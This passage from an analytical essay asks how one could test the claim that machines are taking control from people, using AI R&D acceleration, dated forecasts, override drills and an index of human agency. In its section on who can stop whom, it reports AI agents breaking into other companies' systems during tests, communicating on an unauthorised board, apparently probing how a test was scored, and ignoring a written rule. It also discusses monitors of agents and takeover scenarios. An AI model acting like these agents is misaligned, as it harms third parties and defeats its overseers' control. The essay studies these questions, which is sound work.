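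Few outsiders can check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but argued that the details would help others go faster too, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That may be a good reason to redact, but the public still has to rely on METR's judgment about evidence that Anthropic chose to show it.

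Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model told METR that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Anthropic's engineers merge eight times as much code, yet its models are improving only about twice as fast. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, as Anthropic notes. But even a real twelvefold gain in productivity could make models improve only twice as fast if researchers spend much of their time waiting for training runs or for colleagues' approval. Anthropic reports that human review of code has become a bottleneck, as review did for the insurance manager with 50 decisions a day.

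A single doubling of the pace does not show that the feedback loop can keep outpacing the growing difficulty of research. METR saw no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that superintelligence would follow within a year if the acceleration compounds, though she calls this extrapolation naive. All the evidence for compounding comes from a little over a year at one company, during which AI's contribution grew but other causes also played a part.

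Anthropic still decides for itself when this acceleration has gone too far, though outsiders can now dispute its judgment in public. Its safety policy sets a threshold for progress that has "dramatically accelerated" because of AI, at roughly twice the fastest rate that the company sustained before AI contributed much. In a filing for its stock-market listing, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

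### Who can stop whom

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. A separate METR investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another but had been exchanging messages on an unauthorised board. The break-in took place between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI says it did not establish until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during badly configured tests, some of which dated back to April, Anadolu Agency reported.

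These incidents show that developers cannot reliably keep their agents within set limits and may not notice a failure for days or months. They do not show that the agents could have resisted a developer who was trying to stop them. OpenAI moved to contain its agents as soon as it knew. The incidents also do not clearly show that the agents had goals of their own. METR thought the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test was scored, so they seem to have been pursuing a task people had given them, by means those people had not allowed.

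Developers also stopped some of their own work. Ghaffary notes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused part of its training after the attack. According to Reuters, OpenAI later shelved the public release of a new model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The pause and the shelved release are evidence of human control, since in both cases the company gave up something valuable and no machine prevented it. But they show only that a developer can stop a model it still holds on its own computers. Recalling a model thousands of firms had come to depend on would be harder, and recalling one that anyone could download would be practically impossible.

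It is less clear that anyone can stop the developers. At the end of November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, to improve its security and the quality of its safety work. It will also wait 14 days before using each new leading model for research that makes later models more capable. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a newsletter article, objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see training start, and that Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the 14-day wait. The article accepts that the delay was probably genuine, because Anthropic had already mentioned one in its stock-market filing, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

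The same article distinguishes between telling an agent what to do and making it impossible to do otherwise. Its author runs coding agents under a file of written rules, and one of them twice sent code to a shared server although a rule in capital letters forbade it. A program that blocks the command would have worked even if the agent ignored the rule. Barriers should therefore count as stronger evidence of control than instructions.

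According to figures Anthropic has published, about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on its busiest internal platform in August 2026. A monitoring program checks each action before it takes effect. That month it examined more than a billion agent decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, according to Mint, or more than 20,000 actions. A second system reviews what agents have already done, and each week it flags about 100,000 records for further automatic checks and passes the 50 most urgent cases to people.

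People therefore see about 50 of these cases in a week when agents make well over 200 million decisions. They also see plenty of the agents' work while directing it, so this is not the only human check. The arrangement is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, but it also resembles what Kulveit and colleagues fear. Which description fits better depends on how many harmful actions get past the monitors. The number of blocked actions cannot show that, because a low rate of blocking could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitors miss a lot. To find out, testers would have to plant harmful actions and count how many the monitors catch.

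Explanatory weight is the only sense of dominance that nobody has tried to measure. The Hugging Face attack is a small example, because people's choices alone could not explain it. Someone had to read the agents' messages to learn why they did it. But most of what historians are likely to record about AI in 2026, including the stock-market listing, the pauses and the quarrels over regulation, can still be explained by the decisions of executives and politicians.

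### Web traffic and share trading

People who think that machines already dominate often cite two numbers. The security company Imperva reported that automated programs accounted for 51 per cent of web traffic in 2024, and by most estimates programs have carried out the bulk of share trading in the United States for well over a decade. Both numbers measure activity, which is weak evidence of how much machines decide or control.

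A program that copies a million web pages to build a search index generates far more traffic than a person who spends an hour reading one. If the machine share of all requests jumped to 90 per cent tomorrow, the most likely reason would be that someone had launched more crawlers. Automated traffic also includes requests from programs that check prices, guess passwords or test whether a site is working, though many of these are too simple to be agents in any demanding sense. Estimates of automated traffic vary with the websites that a security company protects, and security companies have an interest in finding a lot of it because they sell defences against it.

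Trading figures have a similar fault, because a count of trades does not separate programs that choose what to buy and sell from programs that only carry out orders. Suppose the trustees of a pension fund decide to sell a million shares, and a program splits the sale into 5,000 orders of 200 shares to avoid disturbing the price. If each order counts as a decision, the program made 5,000 and the trustees made one. But the trustees had more influence on the outcome, since different trustees might not have sold at all, and a different program would have changed the proceeds by only a fraction of a per cent. Some programs do choose what to buy and sell, and their trades are better evidence that people have delegated decisions to machines.

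Trading programs gained no lasting power even from the Flash Crash of 2010, and exchanges then introduced rules to halt trading in such cases. A measure of dominance is too easy to satisfy if machines would have met it in 2010, or search engines in the 1990s.

### The measures side by side

| Sense of dominance | Best available measure | Latest value | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical impact | Data centres' share of world electricity, from IEA estimates | 1.7% in 2025; perhaps 0.6% for AI-focused sites | Includes much that is not AI, and shows nothing about who directs the machines |
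| Output: proceeds | Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic as a share of gross world product | About 0.11% in mid-2026 | Unaudited run rates; falling prices hide growth in the work done |
| Output: work | US firms that use AI, from the Census Bureau's survey | 22% in July 2026 | Counts slight and heavy use alike |
| Decisions: doing | Share of merged code that Claude wrote, by Anthropic's count | Over 80% in May 2026 | One unusual company; counts lines, whatever their importance |
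| Decisions: directing | Share of AI research and development that Claude led, by Anthropic's index | 26% in August 2026, with none fully autonomous | Claude did the rating; counts tasks, whatever their importance |
| Control | Whether people detect and stop agents that exceed their limits | OpenAI took about a week to trace the July attack to its agents | Leaves out every case that nobody noticed |
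| Explanatory weight | None | Unknown | Depends on historians' judgment, usually much later |

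## How the claim could be supported or refuted

Almost every measure of AI use is rising, so anyone who already believes that machines are taking over can find new support every month. A fair test of the transition claim requires deciding what would count as evidence before looking at it.

### Setting the terms in advance

A scholar would first have to choose one sense of dominance, because figures about output cannot refute a claim about control. They would then have to choose a measure, a threshold and a date. For example, a claim about control might be that by 2035, more than half of a country's hundred largest firms will be unable to reverse a major decision made by software in less than a month after it is made. The numbers are arbitrary, but anyone could check the claim in 2035. Similarly, the geologists who proposed the Anthropocene had to name a lake, a marker and a year, which made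 their proposal specific enough to be voted down.

Testing the claim also requires a serious rival explanation that predicts something different. One such rival is that AI is spreading through the economy as electricity did, while people continue to decide what it is used for. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) uses public figures on AI investment, firms' use of AI, robots, energy demand and jobs to examine whether economic action is shifting towards machines. It does not claim that the shift is complete, or that AI caused any change in output or employment. These figures could change in much the same way if AI were an ordinary technology, so they cannot be used to decide between the claim and its rival.

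Finally, the scholar has to name results that would count against the claim, much as Roodman wanted growth modellers to specify their models' errors. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technical progress. A ten-year plateau in what AI can do would therefore count against these accounts. So would a long run of cases of firms taking decisions back from software quickly and cheaply.

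Experts can also say in advance how they would interpret a result. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute tried this with 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records. They described several hypothetical test results and asked how much AI progress would speed up, and how society would change, after each one. A group of 18 is too small to be conclusive, but people who have stated their interpretation in advance find it harder to explain away an unwelcome result later.

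Researchers could build five tests of the claim from the existing literature. These would examine what keeps running when either humans or machines are absent, whether machines could maintain themselves, whether people can reverse machines' decisions, whose goals explain events, and whether a chosen time series shows a lasting break from its earlier pattern.

### Removal and self-maintenance

The removal test is to imagine taking away either the humans or the machines and consider what would stop. Cotra proposed an extreme version in January 2026, asking whether AI systems could keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died and left them with the existing chips, power stations and robots. She thinks today's systems clearly could not.

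The effect of removing machines is easier to study, because they sometimes fail. On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. Researchers could record what stopped in each failure, for how long, and what people did instead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) predicts that it will eventually be impossible to separate essential infrastructure and markets from AI without risking collapse. If so, failures of the same length should do more damage every year.

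The test's weakness is that it detects dependence, which is not the same as dominance. North American cities in 1872 depended on horses, for example, although horses did not run them. When influenza disabled most of the horses that autumn, deliveries stopped, and firemen in Boston had to drag their engines by hand to a fire that destroyed much of the business district.

The self-maintenance test is whether machines could build, power and repair themselves. According to Cotra, this would involve maintaining the power supply and buildings, mining quartz, turning it into silicon wafers and then chips, and inventing substitutes for materials that ran out. To measure progress, researchers would need to know how many hours of human work each step still takes and how hard the workers would be to replace.

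Cotra thinks it more likely than not that machines will pass this test within ten years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he thinks it may never happen. Their disagreement in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* is largely about robots. Cotra thinks humanoid robots lack good enough minds, and that better AI will supply them. Lee thinks their bodies are also inadequate, especially the hands, and wear out too quickly.

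The number of robots at work depends heavily on how long each one lasts. If makers produced 10,000 robots this year and doubled production every year, annual output would pass 100 million in the fifteenth year. But if each robot lasted only a week, keeping 100 million at work would take 5.2 billion replacements or repairs a year.

Lee also doubts that machines would have enough of the unwritten knowledge that industry depends on. He says that if everyone who works in the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with all the machines and textbooks. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because it is profitable, and that more capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error. A manufacturer could test a small part of this dispute by asking an AI system to restart an idle production line without help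 from anyone who had worked on it.

The self-maintenance test would show whether machines need people, but not whether they are in charge. Machines could dominate long before they passed it, just as kings ruled while depending on farmers. Lee describes a society in which AI makes all the high-level decisions and people wearing cameras and earpieces do what it tells them. He thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can replace people, although it would take tens of millions of workers and he hopes they would refuse. Machines could also pass the test and still obey their owners.

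### Override

*Human-controllable AI* (2025) states that human control requires people to set a system's main goals and keep the final authority to reject or change what it produces. It adds that their choices must actually shape the outcome. Researchers could test this by sampling consequential machine decisions, having the responsible people try to reverse them, and recording how often they succeed, how long it takes and what it costs. The researchers would have to set a maximum acceptable cost beforehand, such as 1 per cent of the organisation's yearly budget.

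A right to object does not by itself show that people can override a machine. Between 1999 and 2015 British courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters in cases that relied on the Post Office's Horizon accounting software, which had reported money missing when it was not. Defendants could appeal throughout, but the High Court did not find the software unreliable until 2019, and Parliament did not quash most of the convictions until 2024. By then many of the victims had lost their homes, their savings or their liberty, so any reasonable limit on time or harm would make this a failed override. The failure was also human, because the software had no goals of its own and managers and prosecutors had defended it.

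Records of past reversals can mislead, because people mostly attempt the ones they expect to be easy. To avoid this problem, an inspector could choose systems at random, switch each off for a day, and see whether the staff could do the work. These drills would have to happen every year, since *Superintelligence Strategy* expects people to lose the skills they would need to take command again. If the same drill caused steadily more disruption over the years, that would be better evidence of a gradual transfer than any single failure.

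### Explanation and lasting breaks

The explanation test compares two accounts of what a machine did, one based on its own goals and the other on the goals of its owners and users. Almost any behaviour fits some goal after the fact, so researchers should judge the accounts by their predictions. One team could study the owners' instructions and commercial interests, while another studied how the machine had behaved in unrelated tasks. Both would then predict what it would do in new cases where the two accounts implied different behaviour. If the second team's predictions were consistently more accurate, the machine's own tendencies would explain more of its behaviour than its owners' wishes did.

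This would require detailed logs, which AI companies hold and rarely publish. It would also work badly when people and machines act together. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that before people compete with independent AI agents, they will probably compete with teams of people using AI. Those teams might outperform people working alone while producing work that expresses different values. Researchers might then be unable to explain the results by either the owners' goals or the machine's. They would have to give the same tasks to people without AI and look for consistent differences.

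The last test is whether a series chosen beforehand, such as output per hour worked or workers' share of national income, shows a lasting break. Nordhaus came close to this in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, where he first worked out what an approaching singularity should look like in economic data and then checked for it. In one of his simulations, described in Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model*, the number of workers stays constant and technology makes capital 10 per cent more effective each year. He set the elasticity of substitution at 1.25, which means that when information capital becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to labour, firms use 1.25 per cent more of it relative to labour, and so spend a growing share of their money on it. Capital's share of income then rises and growth accelerates, although the rate of innovation stays constant.

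Nordhaus derived six predictions, and four of them had the wrong sign in the data he used. Gulf News' *Robot-driven super productivity still a fantasy* reports that productivity was not accelerating, that the prices of investment goods were not falling faster relative to wages, and that the stock of capital was not rising rapidly relative to output. Capital's share of income was rising, but modestly. These results are now old, but the method is good because data can contradict the predictions.

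A break test is slow, and it can miss a smooth change like the one in Nordhaus's simulation. Growth could also accelerate sharply while people still owned and directed every machine.

### What each view predicts

These tests are most useful where the competing views predict different results. Evolutionary writers say little about wages or growth, so the table's entries for them are the least certain.

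| View | Workers' share of income | Growth | Reversing decisions | Who sets the goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary | No firm prediction; falls if machines compete for the same work | No firm prediction | Gets harder as systems that resist removal spread | Nobody; the goals that help systems multiply become common |
| Acceleration | Falls towards zero | Rises sharply | Possible until soon after the first superhuman machine | Superhuman machines |
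| Gradual transfer | Falls slowly towards zero | May rise, but needs no sudden break | Costs more every year | People in name, AI-run institutions in practice |
| Ordinary technology | Changes slowly, as more work becomes supervision | Rises modestly over decades | Stays affordable | People |

*[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, a summary of Nordhaus's tests, gives the strongest form of the acceleration view's prediction about income, which is that capital's share should approach 100 per cent. A moderate fall in workers' share would not distinguish this view from gradual transfer. It might not support either, because workers' share had already fallen in many countries before large language models existed, and economists attribute that fall to causes including foreign competition and cheaper equipment.

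A sharp and lasting rise in economic growth would support the acceleration view. Its absence would not count against the gradual-transfer view, which can be true at any rate of growth. The best evidence for distinguishing gradual transfer from ordinary technology is how hard it is to reverse decisions. This should get harder if the gradual-transfer view is right, and stay manageable if the ordinary-technology view is right. Economists have measured growth and wages for decades, but hardly anyone collects figures on reversibility.

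The gradual-transfer view also predicts that states living off AI revenue will neglect their citizens. *Position* (2026), which argues for a tax on AI use, supports this prediction by comparing such states with oil states, but it wrongly claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Saudi Arabia is rich but has no elected national parliament. A test of the prediction should measure whether citizens can change government policy, because a government might pay generous benefits to people it no longer listens to.

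### How much evidence should change a belief

Bayes' theorem gives a rule for how far a piece of evidence should change someone's confidence in a claim:

P(claim | evidence) = P(evidence | claim) × P(claim) / [P(evidence | claim) × P(claim) + P(evidence | rival) × P(rival)]

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that machines are becoming dominant in the sense of control, and an 80 per cent chance that AI is an ordinary technology under human direction. All the numbers here are invented. News then arrives that data centres are using much more electricity. This had a 90 per cent chance of happening if the claim is true, but also an 85 per cent chance if the rival is true:

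(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.85 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.86 ≈ 21 per cent

The news fits the claim very well and should hardly change anyone's mind, because it fits the rival almost as well.

Now suppose that inspectors run override drills, and most large firms fail. If the chance of this was 60 per cent under the claim and 30 per cent under the rival, the probability of the claim rises much further:

(0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.12 / 0.36 ≈ 33 per cent

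The second result was less likely than the first if the claim is true, but it is stronger evidence for the claim because it was twice as likely under the claim as under the rival. If most firms had passed the drills, the claim's probability would instead have fallen from 20 to 12.5 per cent.

Many pieces of weak evidence can look more persuasive together than they are. Ten facts like the one about electricity would raise the probability from 20 to about 31 per cent if they were independent. But data-centre construction, chip sales, electricity use and AI revenue mostly rise together because they are all parts of the same boom, so ten reports about that boom should raise the probability only a little more than one report would.

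The rule does not determine the probabilities that go into it. A believer might put the chance that firms fail their drills at 10 per cent if the rival claim is true, while a sceptic might put it at 50 per cent, and they would draw very different conclusions from the same result. If they wrote down their figures first, they could see that they disagreed about how well ordinary firms cope without software, which they could then investigate. The example also assumes that either the claim or its one rival is true. Firms might instead fail because they are badly run, and people might be losing control with nobody gaining it.

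### An index of human agency

The claim would be far simpler to test if a single number measured how much control people have. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) proposes such a number, H, which runs from 0, where people have no meaningful agency, to 1, where they have strong and effective influence. The paper defines meaningful agency as people's practical ability, through institutions, to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and change the arrangements that govern AI. This does not require people to supervise every action.

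Nobody can yet say whether the index stands at 0.9 or 0.6 today, or whether it has fallen since last year, because Sienicki and Sienicki give no procedure for finding its value and call it "not a calibrated scale". They also leave open how to treat unevenly distributed influence. A country where everyone has half the influence they could have averages 0.5, and so does a country where half the people have all of it and the rest have none. Averaging across fields creates a similar problem. A society might score 0.9 for schools, 0.9 for courts and 0.1 for its armed forces. The average of 0.63 looks tolerable, but people's lack of influence over the armed forces may determine what happens to the schools and courts.

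Sienicki and Sienicki make the index more useful by pairing it with a second quantity, the probability that people will avoid losing their agency permanently. A country whose government software fails for a month has little agency that month but is very likely to get it back. If a country can still overrule all its machines but has stopped training anyone to do the machines' work, it has plenty of agency now but a greater risk of losing it permanently. Present measurements bear mainly on current agency, while the claim that the human era is over depends on whether the loss is permanent, which no finite record can prove.

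They also suggest measuring the chance that people detect a specified dangerous behaviour in time, the chance that they stop it once detected, and the chance that they recover from a specified disruption. For example, testers might plant 100 faults in an AI system. If the staff notice 80 in time and stop 90 per cent of those, they prevent 72. If they can recover from half of the remaining 28, then 14 do lasting damage. This result would apply only to those faults, that system and that staff, but another team could repeat the exercise and compare the results. Detection counts as timely only if a useful response is still possible, and testers would also have to count false alarms.

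*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests something much narrower than the claim, namely how well AI assistants support their users' agency, and proposes controlled trials to find out whether assistants are reducing that agency. A good score would show that an assistant treats its user well, but not who controls a bank that runs thousands of such assistants. Sienicki and Sienicki themselves suggest that separate measures of oversight, recovery and the power to contest decisions may be more informative than a single score, since one can improve while another gets worse.

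### Scoring dated forecasts

Dated forecasts are useful for testing the claim because forecasters cannot move the threshold afterwards. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts gave an average probability of 11 per cent that by 2040 AI's effect on society will be comparable to the rise of humans. Superforecasters gave 8.5 per cent. Experts considered an effect comparable to that of electricity most likely, at 35 per cent.

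The 11 per cent gives a rough idea of how likely informed people think a change of that size is, but it is not a probability for the transition claim. The scale ranks technologies by impact, so AI could reach the top level as a tool that people control.

A smaller question in the same survey was much easier to check. METR measures the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the tasks would take a skilled human. In late April, the best system could complete tasks of about an hour and a half with 80 per cent success. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported a system that managed 3 hours and 6 minutes. Most of the progress that the median expert expected over eight months had happened within three weeks.

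The panel's question about artificial general intelligence is harder to learn from because the panel's own votes would decide the result, so it partly measures what experts will be willing to call general intelligence. The survey defines it as commercially available AI that outperforms 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists, with 2050 as the median date if that happens. Wording can also cause problems, and the Forecasting Research Institute revised an earlier report on the panel because of an error involving this kind of question, in which respondents predict what others will say.

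Kokotajlo and his colleagues took a greater risk of being wrong with *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 that described, with figures, how AI might advance to superintelligence by the end of 2027. They graded their own predictions in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), and concluded that progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. Averaging by category gives 58 to 66 per cent, but treating each prediction separately gives a mean of 75 and a median of 84, because nearly half of the 15 predictions were about computing power. The project gives a sensible reason for preferring the lower figure, but it should have chosen the method before seeing the results. In an August 2026 update, the project put the pace at roughly 70 to 90 per cent.

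Even a numerical forecast can be hard to score if the starting point is uncertain. The project scored its own prediction of how much AI would speed up software research at only 17 per cent. According to a reply on Second Thoughts, the main reason was that the forecasters had revised their estimate of the initial speed-up. Suppose forecasters believe that AI makes research 1.3 times as fast and predict 1.6 within a year. They later decide that the original figure was only 1.1, and find that it has risen to 1.3. The speed-up has grown by two-thirds of the predicted amount, but it shows no growth when measured from the original estimate.

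Tests can also stop being useful. *AI 2027* predicted that AI would solve 85 per cent of a set of programming problems called SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, but the best system solved 74.5 per cent. In February 2026, according to The Decoder, OpenAI reported that at least 59 per cent of the 138 problems it had audited had tests that rejected correct answers. A scholar who plans to use one measure for ten years therefore needs a rule for replacing it, written before anyone knows which side a replacement would favour.

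The predictions that *AI 2027* has got right so far are about speed and money. It predicted that the leading company would reach 55 billion dollars in annualised revenue in 2026, and the reported run rates of both OpenAI and Anthropic have already passed that. Someone who expected AI to sell extremely well and remain under human direction could have made the same prediction. Accurate early predictions are a reason to take the scenario's dates seriously, but they give little support to the last chapters' account of who ends up in control.

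### Recognising a transition in time

People living through a change do not always know how large it is. In 1798 Thomas Malthus argued that population growth would keep most people poor, just as Britain was beginning to escape mass poverty. The term "Industrial Revolution" became common in English only in the 1880s. A change that happens on a particular day is easier to recognise. Newspapers were announcing an atomic age within days of the bombing of Hiroshima.

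Vinge's version of the claim would be of this kind, and his range of dates ends in 2030. A gradual transfer would be much harder to recognise. Cotra expects a period in which machines do most AI research, people still do occasional tasks in the production of AI, and nobody can tell how replaceable those people are. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that small losses of control may go unnoticed until people have already given up their authority. It suggests that long-term studies might detect the trend earlier, and repeats a request by Kulveit and colleagues for research on the thresholds beyond which people could not recover their influence.

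The claim becomes impossible to test if its defenders treat a lack of evidence as showing only how subtle the change is. Even a gradual change should leave traces, such as drills that cost more each year. If repeated drills cost less instead, defenders should become less confident.

Waiting for proof could nevertheless be a mistake. Suppose the cost of taking decisions back from machines doubles every year, and a country could bear at most eight times today's cost. It would have three years to act. If economists needed ten years of data to confirm a lasting break, their answer would come seven years too late. Cotra likewise says of her own test that people should not wait for a clearly self-sufficient AI population before putting safeguards in place.

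People can act on a claim they think is probably false, as they do when they insure a house against fire. If a precaution costs one-twentieth of the loss it would prevent, it is worth taking whenever the loss is more than 5 per cent likely. In the invented example, even the 12.5 per cent probability that remained after firms had passed their drills would be enough. But this reasoning can justify almost any precaution if the imagined loss is large enough, so the estimate of the loss needs as much scrutiny as the probability. It also matters whether the precaution would work, and whether people could undo it if the danger turned out not to exist.

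Some precautions require so little that they are worth taking on any reasonable estimate of the risk. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend keeping expertise, independent infrastructure, workable alternatives and the right to contest decisions long before any crisis. Override drills would help preserve expertise and provide evidence of how well people manage without machines. If a hospital switched off its diagnostic software for one day a month, its doctors would stay in practice and it would learn how well they managed without the software. The hospital would work a little more slowly on those days, which is a small loss if machines never come close to taking over.
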